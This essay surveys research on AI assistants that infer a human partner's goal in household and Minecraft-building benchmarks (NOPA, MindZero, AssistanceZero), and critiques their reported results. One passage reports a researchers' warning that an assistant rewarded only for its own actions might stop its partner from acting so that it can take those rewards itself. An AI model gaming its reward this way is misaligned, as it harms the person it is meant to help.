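Puig and colleagues tried several kinds of assistant in the help stage. The most effective used the same sort of planner as the partner. When given the true goal, it did better than any other assistant that had to search the apartment for itself, and it still sped up the work when the goal was inferred from the recording. An assistant that relied entirely on reinforcement learning did no better than one that acted at random. It usually picked up the right object but then failed to put it in the right place. A low score in this test can therefore result from poor handling of objects rather than a failure to understand the partner.

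An assistant that acted at random did not significantly change the result compared with the partner working alone. It occasionally helped, because opening cupboards at random let the partner see what was inside.

A competent planner with a randomly chosen goal was actively harmful. It often undid what the partner had achieved, and the two came into conflict in 40% of episodes (65% when the job was putting away groceries or preparing a meal). In one episode, the partner wanted a wine glass on the dinner table and the assistant was pursuing a goal that put it in the dishwasher. Each kept moving the glass back until time ran out. (Real people, whom Puig and colleagues also tested, found ways around such conflicts.)

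The harm was less obvious on combined activities. The partner completed 95.4% of those tasks alone but only 88.6% with help from the planner, which acted on the goal it had inferred. The average speedup was still 0.21. Presumably the planner saved time when the inferred goal was close enough, and sometimes prevented the pair from finishing when a predicate was wrong. The assistant would have looked useful if measured by speedup alone, even though a partner who cared most about finishing the task would have been better off without it.

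### Whether the original challenge tests goal inference

*Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (Du, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a later household benchmark, CHAIC, and compares it with its predecessors in a table. The table marks the online version of Watch-And-Help as involving goal inference but not the original, even though Puig and colleagues trained a goal-inference network for the original and reported its accuracy. The two papers are probably using the term differently. In the original, the assistant infers the goal before it starts helping, whereas in the online version and in CHAIC it has to infer the goal while it helps.

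In the notation of the assistance game, an assistant in Watch-And-Help updates its belief b(θ) once, from the recording. The assistants that Puig and colleagues tested then take the most likely goal and keep it for the rest of the episode. If the partner takes a glass back out of the dishwasher, these assistants learn nothing from it. The rules allow an assistant to learn from such corrections, and Puig and colleagues recommend it, but an assistant can do well on the challenge without it. The assistant also never has to choose between acting on a guess and waiting for more evidence, which was the whole difficulty in the fork example.

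*Communicative Watch-And-Help*, another benchmark derived from Watch-And-Help, has no hidden goal. According to *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), the agents receive a common goal at the start and can send each other short messages. Despite the name, its scores measure how well agents divide up known work.

### Removing the demonstration

In Online Watch-And-Help (O-WAH), there is no recording, and the assistant and the partner start in the same apartment at the same time. Puig and colleagues draw her goal from five types of task:

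| Task | What the partner may want | Possible goals |
|---|---|---|
| Lay the table | 1 to 3 each of plates, forks and one kind of glass, on one of two tables | 12 |
| Load the dishwasher | 3 to 7 items, in any mix of forks, plates, water glasses and wine glasses | 315 |
| Stock the fridge | 3 to 7 items, in any mix of salmon, apples, cupcakes and puddings | 315 |
| Prepare a meal | 1 to 3 each of salmon, apples and one kind of dessert, on one of three surfaces | 18 |
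| Get snacks | A remote control, a condiment and chips on the coffee table | 1 |

That makes 661 goals, which a program could easily list, unlike the goals in the Minecraft game. Helping is difficult because different parts of the goal become clear at different times. A partner who puts a fork in the dishwasher has revealed the type of task, but 205 goals still fit what she has done. The helper can tell whether she wants a fifth item only when she goes to get it or stops. When she is setting a table for dinner, it may be obvious which objects she wants but not which table she wants them on.

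O-WAH is easier than the original in one respect, because both players can see the state of the whole apartment, including what is in the cupboards. In Watch-And-Help, a partner who opens a cupboard might just be searching for an object. In O-WAH she already knows what is inside, so walking towards a cupboard is good evidence that she wants something from it.

The training data consist of 6,000 episodes in which the partner works alone. A smaller set of 300 is used to test how much data a method needs. The test has 100 episodes in two apartments that do not appear in training. The limit is again 250 steps, and Puig and colleagues average the results over three runs.

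### How NOPA decides when to help

NOPA (Neurally-guided Online Probabilistic Assistance), the method that Puig and colleagues built for this test, repeats the following cycle:

1. A neural network compares the current state of the apartment with the state at the start and proposes 20 goals that could explain the changes. It ignores the order of events because it learned from a partner working alone, and a helper's actions would produce sequences unlike those in training.
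2. A planner predicts what the partner would do over the next 15 steps under each proposed goal. (The same planner controls the simulated partner, so its predictions are likely to be unusually good.)
3. When the partner acts, NOPA discards every proposal whose predicted plan does not include that action.
4. NOPA lists the *subgoals* that it could help with. These include conditions in the proposed goals, such as a plate on the kitchen table, and conditions that the partner would bring about on the way, such as having a plate in her hand. They also include putting an object back where it was.
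5. It calculates a value for each subgoal, plans how to achieve the best one, and takes the first action of that plan.

The network makes new proposals when none of the old ones are left, or after 15 steps. Step 3 is a crude substitute for Bayes' rule because it keeps or discards each proposal without weighing how likely the action was. Several proposals can share a goal but predict different routes to it, so a goal can remain even if the partner takes an unexpected route.

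The value of a subgoal e in step 5 is

V(e) = p(e) × max(T_P − T_A, 0) − T_A − 5 × D(e)

Here p(e) is the share of surviving proposals that include the subgoal, T_P and T_A are the numbers of steps the partner and the assistant would each need to achieve it, and D(e) is how much further the subgoal would move the apartment from its original state. The formula adds the time the assistant can expect to save the partner and subtracts the assistant's own effort and any disturbance to the home. Putting back an unneeded fork makes D(e) negative, which counts in the action's favour.

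If a subgoal appears in a proposed final goal but not in the next 15 predicted steps, NOPA sets T_P to 100. This gives an especially high value to subgoals the partner will get to later, which probably keeps the assistant from going for the same object as her at the same time.

#### Why it can be better to hand over a plate

Suppose every surviving proposal includes a plate, but the plate goes on the kitchen table in half of them and on the coffee table in the other half. Without help, the partner would have a plate in her hand in 10 steps and on a table in 15. The assistant could hand her one in 3 steps or put it on either table in 5. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out D(e), which would be about the same for each option.

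| Subgoal | Probability that she needs it | Steps saved if she does | Assistant's effort | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand her a plate | 1 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Put it on the kitchen table, destination unknown | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Put it on the kitchen table, destination known | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Putting the plate on the right table would save more time, but handing it to the person is useful whichever table she has in mind. Once the assistant knows which table she wants, it should put the plate there itself. NOPA doesn't need a special rule about when to be cautious, because it already chooses cautious help when that help is useful under more of the remaining goals.

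In an episode where the partner was laying a kitchen table for three, NOPA stayed idle for the first eight steps. When she picked up a fork, NOPA went to get a plate, since she evidently needed at least one place setting. Two steps after taking the fork, she walked towards the kitchen table, which made it clear where the settings should go. NOPA worked out only later that she was expecting three people.

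### Which parts of NOPA mattered

NOPA had a higher speedup than every method that did not know the goal. Puig and colleagues give an exact speedup only for the oracle (1.29) and show the rest in a bar chart. NOPA also identified more of the goal early in the task than the alternatives.

The best approach from the original Watch-And-Help, which pursues the single most likely goal, did worse than NOPA. The gap was larger when the proposal network had trained on only 300 episodes and so made more mistakes. Replacing the network's proposals with random ones made goal inference much less accurate. Removing the check against the partner's actions significantly reduced the speedup, because the assistant took longer to infer the goal accurately.

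Returning unused objects, by contrast, hardly affected speed, though without it the assistant made 11.2% more unnecessary changes.

### Can an assistant help without inferring the goal?

The empowerment assistant, which pursues whatever subgoal is most common across random goals, helped little in O-WAH. Puig and colleagues take this as evidence that an assistant must infer its partner's goal online to help effectively.

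Du and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion in *AvE*. Their assistants helped without any information about the goal, although they did not outperform an oracle that knew it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) develops the idea further and also reports favourable results, but only with simulated humans.

I think these results are compatible, because the environments call for different kinds of help.

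Du and colleagues describe their assistant as clearing a path that a person then takes herself. If her path is blocked, she needs it cleared wherever she is going, so this help doesn't depend on her destination. In O-WAH, nothing blocks the partner's path. She takes a long time because she has a lot to carry, and the assistant can save her time only by carrying the things her goal requires.

The goals have little in common. Fetching an apple is one of the most common subgoals, but only 223 of the 661 goals, about a third, include apples. An assistant that ignores the partner's actions will usually be wrong about even a subgoal this common. The O-WAH assistant was also only a rough adaptation of *AvE*. Du and colleagues built a measure of empowerment into the training itself, so the low score in O-WAH doesn't show how the original method would do in these apartments.

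*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns that maximizing a partner's empowerment, which means keeping more options open to them, may work against a goal whose pursuit limits what they can do afterwards. For example, loading the dishwasher makes the plates unavailable for laying the table.

CHAIC provides some evidence from a setting where partners do face obstacles. Its assistants see the world through a camera, and some of the simulated partners have physical limitations. The main score is the share of wanted objects that the pair delivers in the available time. Du and colleagues also measure what share of the objects the assistant delivered were wanted. One of their assistants follows handwritten rules and picks objects without inferring which ones the partner wants. Another combines GPT-4 with a model that recognizes the partner's actions.

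| CHAIC task | Partner alone | Rule-based assistant | GPT-4 assistant | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No physical limitation | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Wheelchair user, rooms blocked by obstacles | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Shopping with a bicycle | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

In the obstacle task, 47% of the objects the GPT-4 assistant delivered were wanted, compared with 17% for the rule-based assistant, yet the assistant and its partner together delivered no more of the wanted objects. Du and colleagues observed that assistants driven by language models often carried objects by themselves when it made sense to clear the way first. In the shopping task, 74% of the GPT-4 assistant's deliveries were wanted, compared with 44% for the rule-based assistant, and this better inference went with a better result.

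These comparisons are rough because each task has only 12 test episodes, the experiments date from mid-2024, and the oracle has perfect object recognition as well as knowledge of the goal. They still suggest that the value of inferring the goal depends on what is hindering the partner. If the obstacle is the same under every goal, the assistant can help a lot without knowing which goal she has. If she mainly needs particular objects, the assistant has to find out which ones.

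Like the empowerment assistant, NOPA looks for help that is useful under many goals, but it considers only goals that still fit the partner's behaviour, and this set shrinks as she works.

### Training a language model to explain behaviour

NOPA's proposal network learned from thousands of episodes labelled with the true goal. Such labels are easy to get in a simulator, but nobody has them for ordinary life at home. In *MindZero*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to infer goals without labels.

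The model reads a description of the apartment and the partner's actions so far. It then writes down several possible goals g₁, g₂, … with a probability qᵢ for each. Training rewards it by

R = Σᵢ qᵢ [ log P(actions | gᵢ) + log P(gᵢ) ] − Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

The likelihood P(actions | gᵢ) is high when someone with that goal would probably have acted as the partner did. The prior P(gᵢ) is high when the goal is plausible on its own, and low for a goal like putting an apple in the dishwasher. Without the prior, the model could gain reward by including every object in the apartment in its guess, since almost anything the partner picked up would then fit. The last term, the *entropy* of the probabilities, measures how spread out they are and rewards the model for keeping several possibilities open.

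For any fixed list of goals, R is highest when each qᵢ is proportional to P(actions | gᵢ) × P(gᵢ), which is Bayes' rule restricted to the goals on the list. In the fork example, after the partner goes back for a second plate, the products are 0.4 for a table for two and 0.025 for a table for one. With natural logarithms, assigning the correct probability of 94% to a table for two gives an R of −0.86, compared with −0.92 for complete certainty in a table for two and −1.61 for a 50–50 split. Without the entropy term, certainty in the most likely goal would always score at least as well as any other answer, so the model would learn to commit to one guess however weak the evidence.

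In the household experiments, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, estimated both the likelihood and the prior during training. The method needs no record of the partner's actual goal, but it depends on how the larger model interprets her actions. After training, the small model produces its list in a single pass, without the larger model.

Zhang and colleagues passed the inferred goals to NOPA's helping planner in O-WAH. They also tested the models in a 10 × 10 gridworld where the partner wants to put two of eight coloured objects next to each other, which gives 28 possible pairs. The figures below are speedups in percent.

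| Source of the inferred goals | O-WAH | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | −2.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, untrained for the task | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3, 235 billion parameters | 12.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, trained with MindZero | 19.1 | 23.0 |

(The gridworld experiments used versions of Qwen3 that can process images.)

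The small model was more helpful than the large one that had judged its answers in training, perhaps because judging whether an action fits a proposed goal is easier than proposing the right goals. Training did not work for every model. Llama-3.2-3B could not produce its guesses in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first taught it to imitate outputs from a larger Llama model. It seems to have copied the poor quality of those outputs as well, and reached only 4.3%.

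### Why good guesses can produce no help

GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash gave no speedup in the gridworld because their guesses kept changing. The assistant would set off towards one object, turn round when the guess changed, and fail to pick anything up before the task ended. An assistant has to be right for several steps in a row, and a test that scores a single answer at one moment doesn't measure this.

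Zhang and colleagues also ran such a test, with two-choice questions about the partner's goal in the same gridworld. Gemini-3-Flash answered 68% correctly, well above chance, but provided no help when it had to act. The two formats are not perfectly matched, because the questions offer two options while the assistance task requires the model to propose pairs of objects from scratch. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat question-answering scores as a measure of assistance.

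MindZero also had an advantage in the gridworld comparison. Its prompt included the rule that the partner always picks up the nearer object first, and required the model to list each pair in that order. The untrained models received less constrained prompts. The same hint might have reduced their instability, as might a planner that changed direction only after a guess had stabilised.

Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method, using the 4-billion-parameter model in O-WAH:

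| Version of MindZero | Speedup (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 19.1 |
| No prior on goals | 17.0 |
| One hypothesis instead of several | 10.3 |
| No entropy bonus | 5.2 |

Much of the benefit comes from keeping several possible goals open, which fits NOPA's advantage over the assistant that pursued only the most likely goal. Removing the entropy bonus hurt performance even more than allowing only one hypothesis. Without the bonus, the assistant could still list several goals, but it tended to put nearly all the probability on one of them too early, so the planner treated a weak guess as nearly certain.

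### What the speedups can be compared with

It is tempting to set MindZero's 19.1% beside the oracle's 1.29 in the original O-WAH experiments and conclude that the assistant achieves about 15% of the possible speedup. Both papers do use the same formula for speedup, so 1.29 is 129%, but the experiments differ in other ways:

- Puig and colleagues tested 100 episodes from all five task types. Zhang and colleagues generated 16 new ones from four types, leaving out the snacks.
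- Puig and colleagues let both players see the whole apartment. Zhang and colleagues describe their household setting as partially observable, although their sample prompt lists the contents of closed cupboards.
- Puig and colleagues kept the test apartments out of training. Zhang and colleagues say they did the same, but their appendix lists one apartment under both training and testing.

Zhang and colleagues did not report an oracle for their own episodes, so nobody can say how much faster the partner could have been with ideal help. With 16 episodes, the lead of 1.4 percentage points over Gemini-3-Flash is also too small to establish which is better. The rise from 2.3% to 19.1% for the same small model is much stronger evidence that the training works. (Both papers also report trials with human players.)

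The large models were not trained for the task, and Zhang and colleagues switched off extended reasoning because the assistant had to respond in real time. Reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on household questions from 65% to 73.5% but made no difference to its answers in the gridworld. Whether it would help in O-WAH depends partly on how long a partner can wait. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash now have successors, which seem to have no published O-WAH scores, so the older models' results are a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

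## Minecraft building: the assistance game and AssistanceZero

The Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG) has far more possible goals than Online Watch-And-Help. Laidlaw and colleagues presented it at ICML 2025 together with AssistanceZero, a method for training an assistant to play it. The partner sees the blueprint of a house as a transparent overlay and starts building. The assistant sees only the structure so far and the partner's actions.

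### Blocks, moves and houses

The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. At each step, a player can do nothing, move to a neighbouring location, place a block or break one. Players can reach only nearby locations, so most actions are impossible at any step.

Laidlaw and colleagues count more than 20,000 possible actions. With ten block types and 1,100 locations, there are 11,000 ways to place a block and 1,100 ways to break one. The total seems to include another 11,000 ways to hand a block to the other player, which matter only in a version of the game where players have to collect their blocks. The experiments used unlimited blocks, which makes the task harder for the assistant because it can't help just by fetching material.

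MBAG runs in its own simulator, which is about 100 times as fast as Minecraft and makes long training runs practical. The simulator can also connect to the real game, so people can play with the same assistants.

The blueprints come from CraftAssist, an earlier project whose researchers asked people to build any house they liked in Minecraft. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank the larger houses to fit a space of 9 × 8 × 8 blocks. They kept the training and test houses separate, so memorizing blueprints would not help an assistant in the test.

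### How anyone could infer one of 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

A space of 9 × 8 × 8 has 576 locations. With ten block types, that allows 10⁵⁷⁶ arrangements, nearly all of which look nothing like a house. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate that there are 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, but don't show how they got that number. It must refer to possible blueprints, since the dataset itself contains far fewer houses. Whatever the exact number, there are too many goals for an assistant to keep a separate probability for each one, as the assistant in the fork example did.

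Watching the partner build can help the assistant predict later blocks because people build houses with straight walls, level floors and roofs that continue in the same pattern. A few stones in a row are good evidence for more stones in the same row. Two courses of a wall also show roughly where the roof will go, though not where the windows will be. If the block type at each location were independent of all the others, watching would be useless, because the assistant would learn about each block only after the partner had placed it.

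The assistant can therefore give some kinds of help, such as digging the foundation, long before others, such as adding the final decorations. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the building task partly because it offers this range.

### A reward that discourages guessing

The reward depends on the *edit distance* d(s, θ), the smallest number of blocks that someone would have to place or break to turn the structure s into the blueprint θ. Both players receive

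R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

where s′ is the structure after they have acted, so a correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two distances the other way round, which would punish correct actions. The text beside it says that a correct action earns +1, so the printed sign is evidently a slip.)

Over a whole episode, these rewards add up to the total fall in distance. If the partner would have finished the house alone, no assistant can increase that sum. Help can then increase only the discounted total, in which later rewards count for less. The discount factor was 0.95 per step, so a block placed now counts as 1, but only about 0.36 if the partner places it 20 steps later. The reward favours speed and contains no term for the partner's effort. In practice, faster building tends to save the partner effort, since the partner doesn't need to place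 a block that is already there.

Suppose an assistant is about to place a block that has probability p of being correct. The expected immediate reward is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is positive only if p is above one half. An untrained assistant is nowhere near that. Even at a location where the house does have a block, a random choice among the nine solid types is right one time in nine, for an expected reward of −0.78. At a location that should stay empty, every choice loses 1. The assistant soon learns that building is a bad idea. Once it has stopped building, it no longer finds out which blocks would have been right.

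The exact size of this penalty is unclear because, according to an appendix to the paper, placing the wrong type of block where one is needed earns 0. Under that rule, the random choice would gain 0.11 on average where the house has a block and lose reward only where the house has empty space. The stricter rule fits the definition of edit distance better, since somebody has to break the wrong block before placing the right one.

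### Why ordinary reinforcement learning produced idle assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. PPO plays many episodes, makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected, and limits how much the policy can change in one update. PPO builds houses easily when it can see the blueprint, so placing blocks isn't what makes the task hard.

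The reward is a very noisy signal when the blueprint is hidden. The assistant earns a point whenever its partner places a correct block, even if the assistant is standing still, and loses a point when a sensible guess turns out wrong. This noise accumulates over episodes that can last 1,500 steps. PPO has to use this signal alone to learn both what the partner is building and how to help.

The researchers tested each assistant on 1,000 episodes with a simulated partner that they had made by behaviour cloning, from recordings of people building houses. The rows below add one change at a time:

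| Assistant | Goal completed by the pair (%) | Partner actions | Goal built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (partner alone) | 70.8 | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6 | 203 | 0.0 |
| Memory removed | 72.4 | 200 | 2.2 |
| Reward only for the assistant's own actions | 74.0 | 200 | 3.5 |
| Extra training signal for block types | 74.1 | 191 | 7.2 |

Removing the network's memory improved results slightly, which is surprising because the evidence about the partner's goal is in the game's history. The network's input includes who last changed each location, so the current grid still contains some of that history.

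The change to the reward removed the noise that the partner's actions added to it. Without this change, according to the appendix, assistants either moved about without building or kept placing and breaking the same block. But an assistant trained this way is no longer playing an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may gain reward by stopping the partner from acting so that it can take the same actions itself.

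The last change gave the network direct feedback on its choice of block type at locations where the house has a block. The researchers faded this signal out over the first two million steps. The change produced the only PPO assistant that saved the partner a noticeable amount of work.

The small gains look less reliable in a longer list of 21 PPO variants, which gives 0.0% for what appears to be the same setting as the 3.5% in the table. Only two of the 21 assistants built more than 1% of the goal, and one had a contribution of −14.4%, meaning it did more damage than building. Several variants also learned to predict the blueprint as a side task, but the best PPO assistant was not one of them. Learning to predict the goal apparently isn't enough if the assistant doesn't use the prediction to choose its actions.

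### Planning with a predicted blueprint

AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with *Monte Carlo tree search*, which tries out many possible sequences of moves before choosing a move. This search requires information about what each move leads to and who has won. An assistant in MBAG lacks the equivalent information, because the next state depends on what the partner does and the reward depends on the blueprint.

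AssistanceZero learns to predict both. Its network reads the history h and has four outputs, or *heads*:

- The *policy head*, π(aᴿ | h), gives a probability for each action the assistant could take.
- The *value head*, V̂(h), estimates the discounted reward still to come.
- The *goal head*, p̂(θ | h), gives a probability for each block type at each location in the finished house.
- The *partner head*, p̂(aᴴ | h), gives a probability for each action the partner could take next.

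The goal head makes such a large set of goals manageable by producing only ten probabilities for each of 1,100 locations. That is 11,000 numbers, whereas a full belief would need around 10⁴⁰⁰. The head's output leaves out how the locations depend on each other. If a wall might be three or four blocks high, the head can give each block of the top row a probability of 50%, but it can't represent that the whole row will be either present or absent.

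Losing the connections between blocks doesn't affect the reward of a single action, because placing or breaking a block changes the distance at one location only. The network can recover the connections when the partner acts. For example, after the partner places one block of the top row, the network can use the longer history to raise the probability of the whole row.

#### One decision, step by step

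Before each move, AssistanceZero runs a number of simulations from the current history. Each one goes like this:

1. Choose the assistant action a that maximizes Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √(ΣN) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average return found so far for that action, N is the number of times the search has tried it, ΣN is the total for all actions, and c sets how much to explore. The formula favours actions that have done well, along with actions that the policy head recommends but the search has seldom tried.
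2. Draw an action for the partner from the partner head.
3. Work out the resulting structure and add the new state and both actions to the history, which gives h′.
4. Estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals: R̂ = Σ_θ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) × p̂(θ | h′).
5. Continue from h′ until the simulation reaches a history that the search has not seen before, and run the network on it.
6. Pass the discounted rewards and the new value estimate back along the path, and update the averages Q.

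The program then favours the actions that the search tried most often.

Step 4 amounts to the 2p − 1 calculation with a learned p. Suppose the goal head gives a location a 70% chance of being stone, a 10% chance of being wood and a 20% chance of being empty. Placing stone has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and placing wood has 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The search can use these estimates to separate promising blocks from bad ones before the assistant places any, whereas an untrained PPO assistant can learn only from the rewards of past attempts.

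In MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues refine step 4 by scoring the assistant's action with the goal predictions made before the move and the partner's action with those made after it. The partner knows the blueprint, so placing a stone is evidence that the stone belongs there, while the assistant's own action carries no such evidence. If the goal head gave stone a 50% probability before the partner's move and 95% after it, the move scores +0.9 instead of 0.

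Because the search predicts the goal again after each simulated partner action, it can also account for what the assistant is about to learn. Waiting can score higher than acting if the partner's next move is likely to make the goal clear.

#### Training the four heads

AssistanceZero plays many games at once with the simulated partner, stores the results, and adjusts the network to reduce this loss, averaged over the stored steps:

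L = λ₁ KL(π_search ‖ π) + λ₂ (V̂ − G)² − λ₃ log p̂(θ | h) + λ₄ KL(p̂(θ | h) ‖ p̂_old(θ)) − λ₅ log p̂(aᴴ | h)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and G is the discounted reward that followed in the game.

| Term | Effect on the network | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| λ₁ | Moves the policy head towards the choices made by the search | 1 |
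| λ₂ | Moves the value head towards the reward that followed | 0.01 |
| λ₃ | Raises the probability of the true blueprint | 3 |
| λ₄ | Keeps goal predictions close to earlier ones for the same history | rises from 0 to 30 |
| λ₅ | Raises the probability of the action the partner took | 1 |

The λ₃ term requires the true blueprint. The assistant never sees the blueprint during play, but the training program has it for every practice house. A developer using the method elsewhere would need a similar supply of tasks with known goals.

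Laidlaw and colleagues added the λ₄ term because the goal head overfitted to the most recent houses in training. The training set-up probably encourages this, because it runs 256 games at a time and keeps only about the last 1,000 steps of each, which is less than one full-length game. The network therefore learns from a few hundred houses at any moment. The λ₄ term penalizes the network when its current prediction for a stored history differs from the prediction it made when the game was played. This discourages it from, for example, reinterpreting every older game as a stone cottage after training on several stone cottages.

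In a separate test, removing the penalty lowered the share of the goal built by the assistant from 25.2% to 18.1% and raised the number of actions the partner needed from 154 to 167. Each share had a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, so the evidence that the penalty helps is suggestive but not strong. Memory clearly mattered, since the assistant's share fell to −0.6% without it, the opposite of the result for PPO. Memory seems to help only when training encourages the network to store evidence about the goal.

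### Results with a cloned partner

AssistanceZero did far better than PPO with the same cloned partner. The assistant built 27.0% of the house, and the partner's actions fell from 200 to 158. The pair completed 79.8% of the house, compared with 70.8% for the partner alone. The total rose by only 9 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the assistant's building must have replaced work the partner would otherwise have done.

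Laidlaw and colleagues then switched off the search during the test, so the assistant followed only its policy head. This did not hurt performance. The partner still needed 158 actions, and the assistant built 27.3% of the goal. The lead over PPO therefore doesn't come from extra computation during play. By the end of training, the policy head had learned to choose the actions the search would have selected, at least for the short searches used in testing (20 simulations per move, compared with 100 in training).

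Search may still have been important in training, where it supplied the policy head's targets. The training budgets also differed. Going by the settings listed in the paper, AssistanceZero trained for about 8.2 million steps and the PPO assistant for about 4.9 million, and AssistanceZero searched before every move. Longer training might have improved PPO a little, but its assistant had stopped building and so had little to learn from.

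The assistant also learned to use corrections without being programmed to. In a video from Laidlaw and colleagues' study with people, the assistant has built the stone walls one block too high. The player breaks one of the extra blocks, and the assistant helps to break the rest. Because one broken block is strong evidence about the whole row, the goal head can apply the correction to all the extra blocks at once.

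Such corrections matter because ordinary building moves can be ambiguous even when the partner makes no mistakes. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* works out an example with two target shapes. At a certain point, a partner who wants shape A has only one good move, to place a block at the side. A partner who wants shape B could equally well place it at the side or on top, and so chooses the side half the time. If the robot starts with probability b for shape A, seeing a block at the side can raise it no higher than

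2b / (1 + b)

however rational the robot takes its partner to be. With b = 0.3, the result is 0.46, so the robot still favours shape B and completes the wrong structure. If the partner places the block on top, the robot builds shape B as well. A partner who wants shape A has no move that prevents it.

The ceiling exists because the robot interprets every move as if the partner were working alone. It disappears if the partner chooses moves to reveal the goal and the robot expects this. AssistanceZero doesn't train with such partners. The strongest simulated partner in MBAG, a piKL model, plans its moves as though the assistant will do nothing. But unlike the two-shape example, MBAG lets a partner break a wrong block, so a misunderstanding can be corrected.

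### Compared with prediction and imitation

PPO is a weak baseline in this game. Developers train most commercial AI assistants differently. They first train a model to predict a large body of human work (*pretraining*), then train it to imitate good assistants (*supervised fine-tuning*, or SFT), and then often use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues built Minecraft versions of the first two stages.

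For pretraining, they had a model trained to imitate human players build 10,000 training houses. They deleted the blueprints from the recordings and trained a network to predict the builder's next action, something like an autocomplete tool for code. They then sharpened the network's probabilities so that the assistant would build only when the network assigned a high probability to the next action.

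For SFT, they trained that network further on recordings of an experienced Minecraft player who had helped people build without seeing the blueprint. They tested 540 combinations of settings for 100 episodes each, retested the best 20 for 1,000 episodes, and kept the one whose assistant built the largest share of the goal.

The partner in this comparison was a piKL model, a clone with search added, which the researchers chose from eight candidates. It finishes more of the house than the pure clone did:

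| Assistant | Goal completed by the pair (%) | Partner actions | Goal built by the assistant (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (partner alone) | 90.0 | 245 | – |
| Pretraining | 89.8 | 240 | 2.3 |
| SFT | 90.4 | 241 | 2.9 |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6 | 179 | 26.0 |

AssistanceZero saved the partner 66 actions, or 27%, and the other two assistants saved 4 or 5. AssistanceZero's margin of error is wider (11 actions, compared with 4 for the others), but its lead over them is many times larger than either margin.

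Pure prediction helps little because a network that predicts the builder's next move tends to suggest the block the builder is about to place anyway. A good assistant would usually work on another part of the house.

The result for SFT needs more caution. The researchers had only 18 recorded episodes, from five people, and the expert helper appeared in nine of them. That is very little data for learning how to help, and the search through 540 settings can't make up for it. People in the later human study found the expert more helpful than AssistanceZero, so an imitator trained on thousands of expert recordings might perform much better.

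AssistanceZero's simulated partner came from the same 18 episodes, so the method had no extra recordings of people. It also had a simulator to practise in, a set of houses with known blueprints, and a reward that a program could calculate. The comparison is a good argument for using these where all three are available, but it is weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can write down the goal or compute the score.

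AssistanceZero also had the advantage of training with the same piKL partner that Laidlaw and colleagues used in the test. They generated the pretraining data with a purely cloned model and chose the SFT settings with a purely cloned partner. This advantage can't fully explain the results, since assistants trained with other simulated partners also mostly helped partners they had not trained with.

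#### The missing RLHF baseline

Laidlaw and colleagues present assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but they didn't train an RLHF assistant in MBAG. They give three reasons:

- The usual formulation of RLHF has one agent, and MBAG has a second player whose actions also affect the result.
- With language models, raters usually compare two versions of a single response. The equivalent in MBAG would be a single action, and more than half of an assistant's actions are movements. A rater can hardly say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up.
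- For language models, SFT alone can come close to the performance of RLHF.

The objection to rating single actions is convincing, but raters could have compared longer clips, in which one assistant digs a foundation and another wanders about. The appeal to language models is weaker. A model that has read much of the internet may need little fine-tuning to become a good assistant, but we can't infer from this how a network with nine expert episodes would do. The experiment therefore shows that AssistanceZero beats these versions of pretraining and SFT, but we still don't know whether it would beat RLHF in MBAG.

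### Minecraft assistants that receive instructions

For years before MBAG, researchers had used Minecraft to study cooperation, mostly through language. The bots described in Facebook AI's *CraftAssist, a platform for collaborative AI bots in Minecraft* (2019) talk with players by text chat. MBAG uses houses from that project but has no chat. In IGLU, a competition at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, a builder works from written instructions. In MindCraft, also from 2021, pairs of players use dialogue to coordinate a joint task.

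The newer *Talking-to-Build* (2025) gives players an assistant driven by a language model. The player types a request, the language model interprets it, and a program turns the interpretation into Minecraft commands. The assistant waits for a message before it acts.

An assistant that waits for requests never has to notice that a roof is needed. The player has to describe it, and the assistant has to interpret the description, which is still difficult because "put a roof on it" leaves a lot open. In MBAG, the player can't describe anything, so the assistant has to infer the goal from the player's behaviour alone. This makes the test less realistic, because two people building together would normally talk. It also means that MBAG scores don't measure whether the assistant would know when to ask.

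No later research paper seems to have used MBAG to evaluate a new assistant. The one follow-up is a demonstration by the company Gensyn. *Introducing BlockAssist* describes an assistant that follows the AssistanceZero set-up in the real game and retrains on a recording of each user's play. Gensyn reports no measurements of how much the assistant helps, so the published results for AssistanceZero still come from the group that designed MBAG.

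### From blocks to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues end their paper with a proposal for training language models in the same way. The elements of the assistance game would become:

- **Actions and states.** Each message is an action, and the state is the conversation so far.
- **Reward parameters.** θ is a written description of a task that a person might want done, from a large collection of such descriptions. For a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests.
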